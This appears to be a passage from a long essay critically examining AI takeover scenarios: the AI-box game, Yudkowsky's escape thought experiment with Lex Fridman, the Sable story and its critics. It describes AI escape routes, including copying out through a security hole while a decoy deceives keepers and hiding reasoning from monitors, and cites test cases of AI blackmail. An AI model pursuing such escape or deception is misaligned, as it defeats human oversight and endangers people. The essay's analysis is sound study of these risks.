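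No single village took over the world by inventing farming, nor did any single workshop by inventing the steam engine. Neighbours copied the inventions, bought them or traded for the products. Hanson expected AI to develop in much the same way, with many firms and machines improving each other's work. A takeover scenario usually needs one AI to get so far ahead that nobody else matters, and he thought history gave little reason to expect that.

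Two jumps are a small sample, and it's debatable whether they are the right ones. Yudkowsky preferred the evolution of human intelligence, in which a fairly modest change to an ape's brain put one species in charge of all the others, which had no way to acquire the same advantage. Each man had picked the precedent that suited him, so the argument still depended on the author's judgement even when it was grounded in history. But outsiders could now check parts of it, such as how fast farming spread or how human brains differ from chimpanzee brains.

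Five years later, Yudkowsky moved closer to Hanson's standard with a 2013 paper on the economics of an intelligence explosion. In *New report*, a post presenting the paper, he agreed with Anders Sandberg that hardly anybody had treated the thesis formally. In the paper, he asks how much intelligence an AI would gain for each bit of intelligence it invests in improving itself. He proposes that each side write down its return curve and say which curves the historical record already rules out. This moves the argument away from parcels and helpers and towards a quantity that people could estimate, though the paper doesn't establish what the curve looks like.

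Hanson saw some value in takeover scenarios. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that people are consistently overconfident about abstract, distant things, and that AI risk takes up too large a share of serious thinking about the future. He wanted futurists to spread their effort over many scenarios, roughly in proportion to how likely each one is, with some extra weight for those with extreme consequences, which would include a takeover.

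### What is the game testing?

Mark Friedenbach attacked the AI-box game directly in *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* (May 2015), where he announced that he was giving up the reading group he ran on Yudkowsky's collected essays. He had come to think that the essays on physics and AI reached "definitive conclusions drawn from thought experiments only", and that readers were learning to do the same.

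Friedenbach wanted people to study AI danger the way scientists study asteroids. Astronomers built telescopes to work out the orbits. Scientists collected meteorites and sent probes to learn what asteroids were made of, and they fired projectiles at high speed to learn what an impact would do. He wanted similar work on AI, including experimental data on when boxing works and how much that depends on the way the AI is built.

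A reader, John Maxwell, pointed out that Yudkowsky had invented the AI-box experiment and run the first few sessions. "If it's an experiment, I don't know what it is testing," Friedenbach replied. He thought the set-up had nothing to do with how anyone would really develop or control an AI and that its rules favoured the AI player. He was annoyed that people kept citing the games as a reason for him to change his mind.

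Friedenbach accepted that thought experiments can be useful. Einstein's showed physicists that their picture of light and motion didn't fit together, and then observations proved him right. For Friedenbach only the observations counted as evidence. He gave a procedure for anyone who meets a convincing thought experiment:

1. Check whether your existing beliefs contradict each other.
2. Check whether you have overlooked data you already had.
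3. If neither helps, admit that you are confused and look for an experiment.
4. If no experiment is possible yet, act as if you don't know which theory is true.

He thought that without such a discipline he could persuade people of nearly anything they had no data on. One of his examples was the belief that boxing must always fail.

The fourth step of Friedenbach's argument supports a conclusion he may not have intended. If nobody knows whether a box would hold a superintelligence, then acting on that uncertainty means not relying entirely on the box, which is more or less what Yudkowsky recommended. Friedenbach reasoned this way himself about preserving the dead. He couldn't tell which of two theories of consciousness was right, so he favoured freezing people over methods that would work only if one of the theories were true. He had a reason to be less cautious about AI, since he believed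 it could speed up medical research while 100,000 people a day were dying of preventable causes. But that is a reason not to delay AI, and it doesn't show that a box would work.

Several readers thought Friedenbach had defined evidence too narrowly. One asked whether 3,339,799 is a prime number. Someone who knows nothing might say 50 percent. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and only about one in fifteen numbers near this size is prime, so the estimate should fall to 7 percent. But the number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the estimate to about 25 percent. Both revisions are correct, and both came from thought alone. Friedenbach replied that mathematics is a special case and that questions about the real world need evidence from outside our heads.

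Another reader argued that thinking can do more than an experiment to establish a hypothesis. A hypothesis might start out at ten million to one against. By the time a scientist thinks it deserves an experiment, the odds may be 99 to 1 against, and a good result might then change them to 99 to 1 in favour. In the usual measure of evidence, where one bit doubles the odds, the first stage takes nearly 17 bits and the second about 13.

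This is right about good scientists, whose hunches are scrutinized by colleagues and tested against observations for years. It doesn't carry over easily to scenario writers, who also pick one possibility out of millions but may pick it because it is vivid or frightening, in which case the choice adds no bits of evidence.

### Bensinger's reply

The fullest answer came from Rob Bensinger, who handles communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He began by arguing that people have to choose what to do about AI, and which studies to pay for, long before any experiment settles the matter. If they refused to reason without tests, he said, they would still rely on untested judgements but would examine them less carefully.

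He agreed that people should reject a thought experiment that conflicts with well-established science, however compelling it feels. He also agreed with Friedenbach that humans can reason in advance about a mind smarter than their own, at least about its general features. The institute's research depended on such reasoning. If it were impossible, he noted, an intelligence explosion would be doubtful too, because an AI that designs its successor must also predict a mind smarter than itself.

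He asked how Einstein could have arrived at relativity unless his method was a way of arriving at truth. Einstein obviously hadn't picked theories at random, he argued, and even a 1 percent chance of success would be astonishingly good for a guess about the structure of space and time. Another reader answered that Einstein might have been lucky. Friedenbach, a trained physicist, said that his colleagues told Einstein's life as a cautionary tale, because Einstein spent his later decades following his intuition without success.

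Bensinger then explained that the AI-box game was a response to the claim that superintelligences are easy to box because no amount of skill at manipulating people would get one out. He described the game as an "existence proof" against that claim. If human social skill sometimes gets a player out, nobody can dismiss the risk from superhuman social skill. He added that the game would not interest somebody who found the original claim silly, or who thought it would be easy to measure an AI's social abilities and keep it from gaining more.

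A critic in the thread objected that this works only if the game is enough like the real thing. If the "experiment" were a coin flip to decide whether the AI gets out, anyone could reject it as a test without having an opinion about boxes. The critic's main complaints were that the gatekeeper can't walk away from abuse or take a long argument elsewhere to check it, and that real keepers would study transcripts of earlier sessions. Bensinger said that people had repeated the game several times and that a conspiracy to fake the results was unlikely. He wrote that anyone with some other reason to think superintelligences are hard to box, based on a relevant difference between the game and a realistic case, was welcome to raise it, but that doing so would be a change of topic, not an objection to the experiment.

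Bensinger is right that a single real exception refutes the claim that "no amount of skill would be enough", because the claim covers every case. McFadzean came close to making that claim in 2002, but Friedenbach hadn't made it. He was complaining about people who use the games to show that boxes fail in general, as some academic papers of those years did. The differences between the game and a laboratory are relevant to that complaint, so raising them doesn't change the topic.

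John Maxwell's defence was more modest. Ideally, he wrote, researchers would fork the universe, import a superintelligence and watch what happened to a realistic set of safeguards. Since they can't, they have to make do with a smart human and a single gatekeeper. He thought it odd for someone who valued data to throw out some of the only data available without producing anything better. The games were at least real events, and in 2015 there was little other evidence.

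### Thinking is not enough

Maciej Cegłowski, a programmer who runs the bookmarking site Pinboard, mocked the whole subject in a 2016 talk, "Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People". He argued that being much smarter than your opponent doesn't automatically get you what you want. He asked the audience to imagine Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. If the cat didn't want to go in, Hawking's far greater intelligence would be no use to him. Cegłowski also cited the Australian soldiers who went after emus with machine guns in 1932 and had to give up.

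The example of Hawking's cat is a good answer to anyone who treats intelligence as a magic power, but it has an obvious flaw as an answer to the AI-box argument, because Hawking could have asked somebody to catch the cat. He spent most of his adult life using a machine to ask other people to move things for him. An AI in a box would also act through requests to people, and its keepers would understand what it said.

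Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a more serious version of the complaint in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017). He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that a shortage of intelligence is all that holds back progress. In his view, nobody could cure ageing or build a working fusion reactor just by thinking hard about existing results. Somebody has to run new experiments, and the processes in cells and reactors can't be hurried.

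Participants in the argument over Friedenbach's essay had already debated some of this. One wrote that "an artificial intelligence is not a magical oracle," and that an AI nobody had built for social awareness wouldn't suddenly start to outmanoeuvre its keepers. A defender of the institute's views suggested that an AI could at least speed up experiments on software. An opponent replied that this was backwards, because to a mind running a million times faster than ours, a 10-gigahertz processor would seem to run at 10 kilohertz. A program that takes ten minutes to run would seem to take 19 years.

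The defender also argued that humans are probably nowhere near the limit of intelligence. Evolution turned something like a chimpanzee into us in about 250,000 generations, without any engineering skill. In 1850 nobody had reason to think that the fastest possible flying machine would be only ten times as fast as the fastest bird, and the defender saw no better reason to put a similar limit on minds. This is a fair reason to expect that much smarter machines are possible, but Kelly could accept it and still ask how long their experiments would take.

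His objection is strongest against the fast stories. Yudkowsky's AI goes from a solved theory to working machinery in about a week, and most of that week is spent on chemistry, which thinking can't speed up. The objection is much weaker against a story like Bostrom's, where the AI hides for as long as it needs and can run its experiments at human speed. It hardly applies to the escape from the box, because every message the AI sends its keeper is an experiment in persuasion, and the result comes back in seconds.

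### Arguments in disguise

So far the critics disagree about what is wrong with using imagined cases. Philosophers of science have worried about this for longer, because physicists have relied on such cases for centuries.

John Norton, a philosopher at the University of Pittsburgh, has argued since the early 1990s that a thought experiment is an argument in disguise. It draws an inference from assumptions about an imaginary situation and adds colourful details that the conclusion doesn't need. Anyone can remove those details and write out the argument, which is exactly as good as its assumptions and logic.

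Galileo's falling stones show how well an imagined case can work. Aristotle's followers held that heavier things fall faster. If a light stone is tied to a heavy one, then on their view the light stone should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should fall more slowly than the heavy stone alone. But the pair also weighs more than the heavy stone, so it should fall faster, which is a contradiction. Galileo made up the stones, but his opponents supplied the assumption that led to the contradiction, and anyone can check the reasoning without doing an experiment.

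Without the parcels and the helper, Yudkowsky's pathway rests on roughly four assumptions: people could build an AI far more able than themselves, it would want something they would oppose, its ability would be enough to turn an internet connection into physical power, and people wouldn't notice in time. The conclusion follows if all four are true, but there is no contradiction in one of them being false. A story in which the AI fails is as coherent as one in which it wins, whereas Galileo's opponents couldn't give a coherent account of the stones that preserved their theory.

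Norton's account also shows that "one person imagined it" is not quite the right complaint, since Galileo's thought experiments were one person's work too. An argument's quality depends on whether other people can test its assumptions, which was Hanson's version of the objection, and not on how many people thought of it or agreed with it.

The philosopher James Robert Brown disagrees with Norton. He has argued that a few thought experiments let us grasp a law of nature directly, without any hidden argument. But even if he is right about falling stones, it's hard to believe that anyone can grasp directly whether a laboratory would ship a parcel.

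Daniel Dennett worried less about the logic of imagined cases than about their effect on the reader. In 1980 he coined the term "intuition pump" for a story designed to produce a strong gut response. He didn't mean it purely as an insult, and he wrote many intuition pumps himself. His advice, which he credited to Douglas Hofstadter, was to treat the story as a device with knobs, changing one detail at a time to see whether the response stays the same. If the response vanishes when a detail that shouldn't matter is changed, the story is misleading.

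The first thing to vary in the AI-box thought experiment is the prisoner's intelligence. If the prisoner were a talented human con man instead of a superintelligence, and had years to work on a keeper who was free to open the door at any time, most people would still expect some such prisoners to get out. The escape therefore depends less on the AI's abilities than it appears to, and more on the keeper's freedom to decide.

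If the key is held by someone in another building who never reads what the AI writes, the AI can still try to persuade the person at the terminal to persuade the keyholder. That might work, but it no longer seems inevitable. If the builders never installed any network hardware, a keeper who has been persuaded must buy parts, carry them past colleagues and wait at least one night, which leaves time for second thoughts like SoundLogic's.

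What the keepers ask the AI for matters even more. Suppose they ask only for mathematical proofs, and a simple program checks every line before a human sees anything but the verdict. They get something valuable without having to believe anything the AI says. It then hardly seems inevitable that the AI will talk its way out, although it is as clever as before. If they ask for medicines instead, somebody has to decide whether to trust the AI, and the worry that it will talk its way out returns.

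The response still holds under any change that leaves one person at the terminal with the power to release the AI and a reason to trust it. It is much weaker if nobody has to trust the AI, or if the people it talks to can't release it. The keepers in the 2002 proposal needed to trust the AI and could release it, but that doesn't mean no box could work.

### One case and a forecast

Bensinger called the game an existence proof, and much of the dispute comes from people confusing existence claims with forecasts. An existence claim is that something has at least one case, so a single genuine case proves it. If a locksmith boasts that nobody can pick his lock, one burglar who picks it proves him wrong. A forecast is about how likely something is, and a town can't work out how many break-ins to expect next year from one burglar.

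The games show that a human can sometimes talk a determined-sounding gatekeeper into opening an imaginary box. They provide little evidence of how often this happens, since the players weren't a fair sample. A takeover story is weaker evidence because it describes a case that nobody has observed. It doesn't prove that a takeover is possible unless experts could check every step and find it workable. Using it as a forecast also requires a probability for each step.

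Suppose a scenario has seven steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have. The chance that all seven happen is 0.8⁷, or about 21 percent, so the scenario probably won't happen even though each step is likely.

An AI needn't follow the one route a particular story describes. If there are five independent routes, each with a 21 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.79⁵, or about 69 percent. A critic who shows that any particular story is unlikely may therefore have shown very little about takeover in general.

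The routes are not independent, however, because the same author tends to build the same assumptions into all of them. They might all need the AI to be vastly smarter than people and to want something people would oppose. If two of the seven steps are common to every route, the chance that at least one route succeeds can't exceed the 64 percent chance of those two steps, and it comes to about 55 percent. With four steps in common it falls to 40 percent, and if the five routes are really one story, it is back to 21 percent.

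| Chance of each step | One seven-step route | Five independent routes | Five routes with two steps in common | Five routes with four steps in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 13% | 12% | 9% |
| 80% | 21% | 69% | 55% | 40% |
| 90% | 48% | 96% | 80% | 66% |

The range of results in the table is more useful than any single number in it. Estimates of 60 and 90 percent for each step don't sound very far apart, and few people could say which is nearer the truth for a machine that doesn't exist yet. Yet with five independent routes, takeover is unlikely under the lower estimate and nearly certain under the higher one. Friedenbach had said that people should ask how uncertain a probability is before they ask what it is, and here the probability is too uncertain for any single figure to be of much use.

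Yudkowsky knew about these traps and had written about several of them before most of his critics did. His 2007 essay "Burdensome Details" described an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman ran at a forecasting conference in 1982. They asked one group of professionals how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year, and another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and a break in relations would follow. The second group gave a higher probability, even though its scenario required both the break and an invasion, because the invasion made the break easier to imagine. Yudkowsky advised that every added detail be justified separately.

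Yudkowsky came even closer to the lone-author objection in another essay that year, on what he called generalising from fictional evidence. When he brought up advanced AI, people would start talking about *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as if the events in them had happened. He argued that screenwriters choose events because they make a good film, and that viewers who know the film is invented may still let it set the terms of the discussion. The same argument applies to a story about an AI that orders molecules by post. Readers remember the details of Yudkowsky's pathway, although he told them not to rely on them.

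He also warned against the opposite mistake, which he named the multiple-stage fallacy. Dividing an event into more stages can make almost anything look improbable. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination, gave him about a 50 percent chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2 percent overall. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chance at the sixth should be well above 50 percent. Likewise, an AI that has already deceived its builders and made money in secret would be more likely than average to manage the next step.

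Yudkowsky's best argument for telling concrete stories anyway was that critics can find specific faults in them, which they can't do with a vague hope or fear. When a scenario is laid out step by step, critics can find the weak step, and other scenarios often depend on the same one. Kelly's complaint about experiments worked like this, since it applies to every story in which an AI invents new machinery in a week. But the method works only if the author concedes something when a step fails. If the answer is always that a superintelligence would find another way, the author believed the conclusion for other reasons, and critics would do better to ask for those.

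## 2022 to 2026: the takeover story reaches the public

Until 2022, few people outside a small circle had come across an AI takeover story except in films. By then Yudkowsky, the circle's best-known storyteller, was in despair. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a book review for the law and security site Lawfare, opens with a post he published on 1 April 2022, ostensibly as a joke. In it he announced that his institute's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve the alignment problem (how to give an AI goals that its makers would be glad it had) "or even try very hard".

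In June he followed this with "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which gives 43 numbered reasons to expect the worst. The second reason updates the pathway from his 2006 draft, which again involves a laboratory order placed online and an unwitting helper. The resulting machines are now the size of bacteria. They multiply using sunlight and air, spread around the world and enter people's blood. They strike on a timer, and everybody "falls over dead within the same second".

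Yudkowsky offered this plan as a lower bound on what a very capable AI could do, but it is a lower bound only if the plan would work, which nobody knows. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who agreed with much of the list, replied that month that weaker AIs would come first. He argued that before any AI could win with such machinery, others would either have killed people in more boring ways or have greatly advanced human research. In the second case, the defenders would have much better tools than they do in the story.

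Yudkowsky gave the AI box a single sentence in the list, writing that boxing can work only on relatively weak AIs because the human operators are not secure systems.

### Lex Fridman in the box

On 30 March 2023 the podcaster Lex Fridman, who has an audience of millions, released an interview with Yudkowsky that lasted more than three hours. When they discussed how an AI might kill people, Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine that aliens had captured the whole Earth in a little jar and connected it to their internet, and that the people in the jar had a hundred years to think for every hour that passed outside. He then asked Fridman to imagine that he himself was in the box, was made of code, and wanted the aliens' world to be different from how they wanted it. Yudkowsky asked how he would take over that world.

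Fridman's first idea was to manipulate the aliens into building what he needed or copying him onto other computers. Yudkowsky talked him out of it, arguing that an alien asked for help might notice something odd, and that the aliens were so slow that waiting for one to act would take ages. Using a security hole would be much better. Fridman could copy himself out through it and leave another copy in the box to keep writing the aliens' emails, so that they wouldn't notice the escape.

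Twenty-one years earlier, the AI's only way out had been to persuade its keeper, and Yudkowsky had staked money on showing that it could. In the interview, he treated persuasion as a last resort. The change suited the times, because OpenAI was already choosing to connect its chatbot ChatGPT to the internet. A week before the interview came out, the company had announced plugins that let ChatGPT fetch web pages.

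The listener has to accept many assumptions to follow the exercise. At a hundred years an hour, Fridman is about 880,000 times as fast as the aliens. Yudkowsky later added that Fridman is immortal, can copy himself, and is at least as clever as John von Neumann, the mathematician people often name as the quickest mind of the twentieth century. Fridman also has an internet connection from the start and understands the aliens' world well enough to find his way around in it, and the aliens write terrible code. Given these assumptions, it would be surprising if he couldn't escape.

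Fridman kept slipping out of character. He said "humans" when he meant the aliens, and he supposed that somebody had programmed him with a set of objectives. Yudkowsky told him that he was just Lex, with Lex's own motives. When Fridman said he didn't think he would do any harm, Yudkowsky answered that they were only discussing escape and control so far, and gave him a compassionate reason to want control, which was to shut down the aliens' cruel farms.

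Fridman's best objection may have been that a practice can look plainly wrong and still be tied into supply chains and the way people live, so you have to be very careful about interfering with one part of a system you don't fully understand. Yudkowsky replied that Fridman was picturing a human in a human society. For a mind that fast, he said, millions of years would pass before the aliens published their next annual economic statistics. (At a hundred years an hour, the figure is just under 900,000.) He asked whether Fridman wanted to leave the farms running all that time.

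This answers the worry about patience but not the one about ignorance. Fridman would have ages to think about the aliens' economy, but to learn how it responds to a change, he would have to wait for the response. A careful mind might therefore wait for what felt like a very long time, while one that didn't care what it broke could act at once. The exercise puts a considerate person in the box, so to get from Fridman to a dangerous AI, the listener later has to remove the consideration that holds him back.

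Yudkowsky said he wanted to convey that being in conflict with something smarter than you means losing. Some people find this obvious and others don't, and he was using speed as a stand-in for intelligence because speed is easier to imagine. Fridman said he understood but found it easier to think about real AI systems and how they might manipulate people.

Daniel Dennett's advice to turn the knobs on a thought experiment is useful here. If Fridman thought only ten times as fast as the aliens, had no copies and had a well-guarded connection, he might or might not escape. His escape feels inevitable because of the settings chosen. Yudkowsky chose settings even more favourable to the AI in a question session for the podcast Bankless, also in early 2023. According to *Transcript*, a written record of that session, a listener objected that an AI cannot use anybody's atoms unless somebody in the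 physical world acts for it. Yudkowsky asked the listener to imagine being a civilisation of a billion von Neumanns, thinking at 10,000 times human speed and connected to the internet. Such a civilisation would do more than a thousand times as much thinking in a year as everyone now alive. It's hard to believe it would stay helpless, but the dispute is over how anyone gets from a company's next model to that civilisation.

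### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. About a third of the book, which became a bestseller, is a takeover story.

In the story, a company called Galvanic has built an AI named Sable. It remembers what it has done, reasons in numbers rather than English, and gets smarter the more chips it runs on. One night the company sets it to work on hard math problems. Sable concludes that it could get more of what it has come to want if it were free of the company. Galvanic's monitoring doesn't detect this because no one can read the numbers Sable reasons in.

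Sable gets a copy of itself onto computers that Galvanic doesn't control. It acquires money and human helpers, many of whom don't know what they are working for. It is not yet a superintelligence, and it hesitates to build a smarter successor because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. It then releases an engineered virus that gives people cancer. The survivors need AI to design their treatments, so they hand over more and more computing power, while robots take over the work of the sick and the dead. Eventually Sable becomes a superintelligence. It has no further use for people, and its expanding industry kills the rest of them as a side effect.

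In this story, Sable doesn't have to persuade a gatekeeper to let it out. It also takes much longer than the AI in "AGI Ruin", which helps answer Kevin Kelly's objection that thinking can't speed up an experiment, since Sable can use human laboratories at human speed. But it has to stay hidden for far longer, and each month gives people another chance to notice a strange payment or a laboratory with no obvious owner.

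Yudkowsky and Soares say that the Sable story is meant to make an abstract conclusion easier to picture, and that real events would go differently. They compare the problem to an ice cube in a glass of hot water, where anyone can predict that the ice will melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go.

S.K., a LessWrong member, outlines the other chapters in a point-by-point defence of the book. The first six argue, among other things, that researchers can't yet read an AI's reasons from its inner workings, that training gives AIs goals that only loosely match their builders' intentions, and that humanity would lose a confrontation with a superintelligence. The chapters after the story argue that alignment is far from solved and that countries must act together to stop anyone from building such a machine. The claims about training do not depend on the three chapters about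 Sable.

The claim that we would lose is harder to separate from the story. The book argues for it independently, but only in general terms, so a reader who isn't convinced will look to Sable for a worked example. If that example turns out to have many flaws, the authors can fairly say they never promised it would happen, but then they can't also count its vividness in their favour.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

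The sharpest attack on the book's method was *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, which Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) wrote on behalf of Mechanize, a start-up they founded. Mechanize sells AI companies simulated tasks for training their models, and its stated ambition is to automate all work. The international halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would put it out of business. This conflict of interest is a good reason to check the founders' reasoning closely, but it doesn't show where the reasoning is wrong.

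Barnett and colleagues mainly object that the book answers a factual question with parables. The chapter on why AIs would have alien goals contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two extraterrestrials and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink but, by their account, practically no research on real systems. The book's online appendix does list real cases, such as Claude Opus 4 attempting blackmail in a test and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". The appendix says these look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues replied that they look human, since Hitler was human and people also commit blackmail.

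S.K. answered that few ordinary people would declare themselves MechaHitler because of a clumsy instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. In a stranger case, some versions of ChatGPT and Claude kept bringing up spirals, which nobody had asked for and nobody has explained very well. But one reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where somebody had reposted the Mechanize essay, thought the dispute over "alien" was a distraction, because people's preferences differ too, and one superintelligent human might be a disaster for everyone with different preferences.

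This seems right, and it weakens both sides' arguments, because human faults could still be dangerous in an AI much more powerful than a human, and weird faults aren't necessarily deadly.

Barnett and colleagues had a stronger argument about evolution. The book argues that evolution selected humans for having descendants but produced creatures who like ice cream and use contraception, so training an AI for helpfulness may produce something equally far from the target. But natural selection can only adjust the genome, which holds about three billion letters, or less than a gigabyte. The brain has roughly a hundred trillion connections, and most of what they store comes from the person's own life, which evolution can't edit. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains an AI, adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think training an AI is more like bringing up a child. A child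 who grows up in a society where everyone believes that lending at interest is immoral will very probably believe it too.

S.K. pointed out that societies have also taught everybody that extramarital sex is immoral, but less successfully. A more technical reply is that training can adjust every connection but scores only what the AI does on the examples it sees. Many different settings of the network produce the same good answers on those examples and different behaviour elsewhere, and the builders can't tell from training alone which setting they have. When OpenAI trained a version of ChatGPT partly on users' approval, the resulting model flattered users. In one sense the company got exactly what it had trained for, as Barnett and colleagues would predict, but it didn't get what it wanted, as the book would predict.

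They also rejected the idea that engineers will get only one try. The book divides history into a time before AI can kill everyone, when mistakes are survivable, and a time after, when the solution must already work. Barnett and colleagues saw no reason for such a sharp line. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not nearly powerful enough to take over the world. They expect AIs to spend a long time in that middle range while people find and fix their faults. OpenAI's models became far more controllable through this process between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

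Even if progress is gradual, there will be a first AI that could take over, if any ever can. Gradual progress helps because AIs just short of that ability should resemble those that just have it, so what we learn from the weaker ones should apply to the stronger ones. It might not apply if the AIs know how capable they need to be to win. The book compares this to people raising dragons that behave until they are fully grown, then look at each other, nod, and roast their keepers. Barnett and colleagues objected that dragons don't exist, so we can't learn anything from them. That's a little unfair to an analogy, but they are right that the book needs to defend its assumption that AIs would recognize when they could win and act together, which the analogy only restates.

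### What would change anyone's mind

Barnett and the other founders of Mechanize called the book's theory "functionally unfalsifiable", meaning that no observation could show it to be wrong. Millions of people use AIs every day, and hardly anyone catches one plotting to kill everybody. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this is weak evidence about an AI's goals, because companies repeatedly train chatbots to sound friendly and an AI with almost any goal could learn to do so. The founders compared this reasoning to suspecting a colleague who brings cookies to the office. Most conceivable motives for sharing cookies might be sinister, but nobody suspects a colleague of one without a specific reason.

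The cookie argument works because we know from long experience that colleagues rarely poison the cookies they bring to the office. We have no such experience with minds more capable than ours, so each side has to base its starting assumption on something else. But the book's own argument has the same gap. The book claims that most goals compatible with friendly behaviour would end badly if an AI pursued them with great power. This matters only if training picks among those goals more or less at random, and counting the goals can't show that it does.

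The view that present AIs are poor evidence is older than the book. In "AGI Ruin" Yudkowsky wrote that many of the problems of aligning a superintelligence won't appear naturally while AIs are still weak enough to be safe. Bostrom's treacherous turn is one such problem, since it makes a weak AI's honesty a poor guide to a strong one's. S.K. made the same point about takeover, arguing that no existing model could survive without people, so it would gain nothing by killing us all.

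That position is coherent, but it limits what its holders can say about bad behaviour. Suppose today's AIs have a 90 percent chance of misbehaving in striking ways if the "alien drives" theory is true, and a 50 percent chance if the rival theory, that AIs are easy to make nice, is true. Somebody who starts at even odds and sees the misbehaviour should raise their probability for alien drives to 64 percent. If they had seen none, they should have lowered it to 17 percent, a larger change. The blackmail and the cheating can support the theory only if their absence would have counted against it, a rule Yudkowsky himself explained in a 2007 essay.

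The two cases can fairly be treated differently because companies push their models hard towards good behaviour, so misbehaviour that survives this pressure is more informative than politeness that results from it. On this argument, the theory predicts that the pressure will keep failing in new ways as weak AIs become more capable. If faults became rarer over several model generations, including when the models had not detected that they were being observed, that would be real evidence against the theory. It would be even better evidence if researchers could read a model's goals directly and found that they matched what its builders had intended.

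The Mechanize position needs the same scrutiny, because "iteration will keep working" is also a claim about machines that don't exist yet. The position would be weaker if developers patched a fault and a subtler form of it appeared in the next model. It would be weaker still if a model behaved well only when it believed it was being tested, because iteration depends on seeing the problems. Barnett and colleagues also wrote that the most plausible risks are those with direct precedents in existing systems, such as flattery and cheating on tasks. Every serious kind of misbehaviour without a precedent should therefore count against their view.

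A reader on the forum argued that if somebody shows by logic that a future machine would be dangerous because of how it works, it's silly to reply that nobody has seen one. The same reader complained that when researchers do produce a dangerous behaviour in an experiment, critics call the set-up artificial. Both points are fair, but a logical argument is only as credible as its premises, and the premises here are about what training does to large networks, which people can examine directly.

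Another reader offered to bet up to $10,000 against rapid progress or its supposed consequences. Nobody can collect winnings after the end of the world, so the person betting on it can be paid in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if humanity is still around on 1 January 2030. Ignoring interest, this is a good deal for Yudkowsky only if he thinks the chance of extinction by then is above one half. Such a bet turns a vague fear into a prediction that can be proved wrong, though it doesn't test the theory of alien drives.

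### Knowing the winner without the moves

Defenders of takeover stories have a standard answer to anyone who finds a flaw in one. You can't predict the moves of a much stronger chess player, because you would have to be just as strong yourself, but you can predict that you will lose. Yudkowsky was making this argument about Garry Kasparov in 2008, and later versions use the chess program Stockfish. The argument explains how someone could be sure of the Sable story's ending without vouching for any of the events that lead to it.

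In chess, the argument is correct, and a formula predicts the average score without analyzing any moves. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *D* points below the opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(*D*/400)) points a game, counting a draw as half a point. The best programs are rated about 750 points above the human world champion, so the champion should expect a little over 1 percent of the points.

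But the formula is trusted because it is based on a huge number of finished games, and there is no comparable record for taking over the world. Chess players also start with the same pieces, so skill decides the result. A decent club player with a full set of pieces will beat the world's best program if it has only a king and a few pawns. An AI that had just escaped from a laboratory would also start at a disadvantage, because it would have no army.

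Kaveh (2026) makes more or less this objection in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, a LessWrong essay from November. Shahin Kaveh, a physicist who also writes hard science fiction, accepts that a superintelligence could exist and could have goals that people dislike. He objects that extinction scenarios include tens of thousands of words on computer science but describe how everyone dies in only "two or three vague paragraphs". He thinks they assume that the physical world can be hacked like a computer. He argues that an AI would have to move enormous amounts of material around the globe to build a civilisation of machines, which would take a long time however intelligent it was. It would also have to prepare an attack on every continent without being discovered.

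Kaveh's main target was AI 2027, a scenario by a group of forecasters in which an AI kills humanity in 2030 because people are in the way of its factories. The criticism applies somewhat less to Sable, because people keep running the world's industry for it until the robots are ready. The AI in "AGI Ruin" kills everyone in one second, so it would need another way to run the power stations.

An AI that wants to outlive humanity would need to be able to survive without human help. According to *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation in the magazine *Asterisk*, the machines would have to maintain themselves and their power plants, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. One of the speakers thought that this "seems like a requirement" for driving humanity fully extinct, and expected it to be a late milestone. That supports Kaveh's view of the timetable,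 but not the "probably ever" in his title.

How long the hauling takes depends mostly on how fast the AI's machinery can make more of itself. If factories and robots double in number every year, a thousandfold expansion takes about ten years, and people could notice the many ore trucks involved. Yudkowsky's bacteria-sized machines might each weigh a trillionth of a gram. Starting from one, if they doubled every hour and never ran short of materials, they would reach a million tonnes after 80 doublings, or a little over three days, without any hauling. Real bacteria can double faster than that, but they soon run out of food, and no one has shown that an artificial version could grow at such a pace on sunlight and air.

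The argument about logistics therefore depends on whether an AI could design such machines with very few trials. Kaveh's objection fails if it could, and the fastest takeover scenarios fail if it couldn't. The chess analogy can't settle this, because it is about the advantage of a better player, while the dispute is about what is possible.

The book's preferred comparison is with the Aztecs, who couldn't have guessed what the Spaniards' weapons did before they saw them. Hernán Cortés beat a far larger power with a few hundred soldiers, but he also needed two years, many thousands of local allies who had their own reasons to hate the Aztecs, and a smallpox epidemic. His conquest is a decent model for Sable, which also relies on helpers and disease, but a poor one for an AI that wins in a second. It also suggests that an AI's ability to recruit people may matter more than its engineering. And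 an AI wouldn't have to kill everybody to take control, so even if Kaveh is right about extinction, that wouldn't rule out a takeover by 2030.

### When the scenario becomes the evidence

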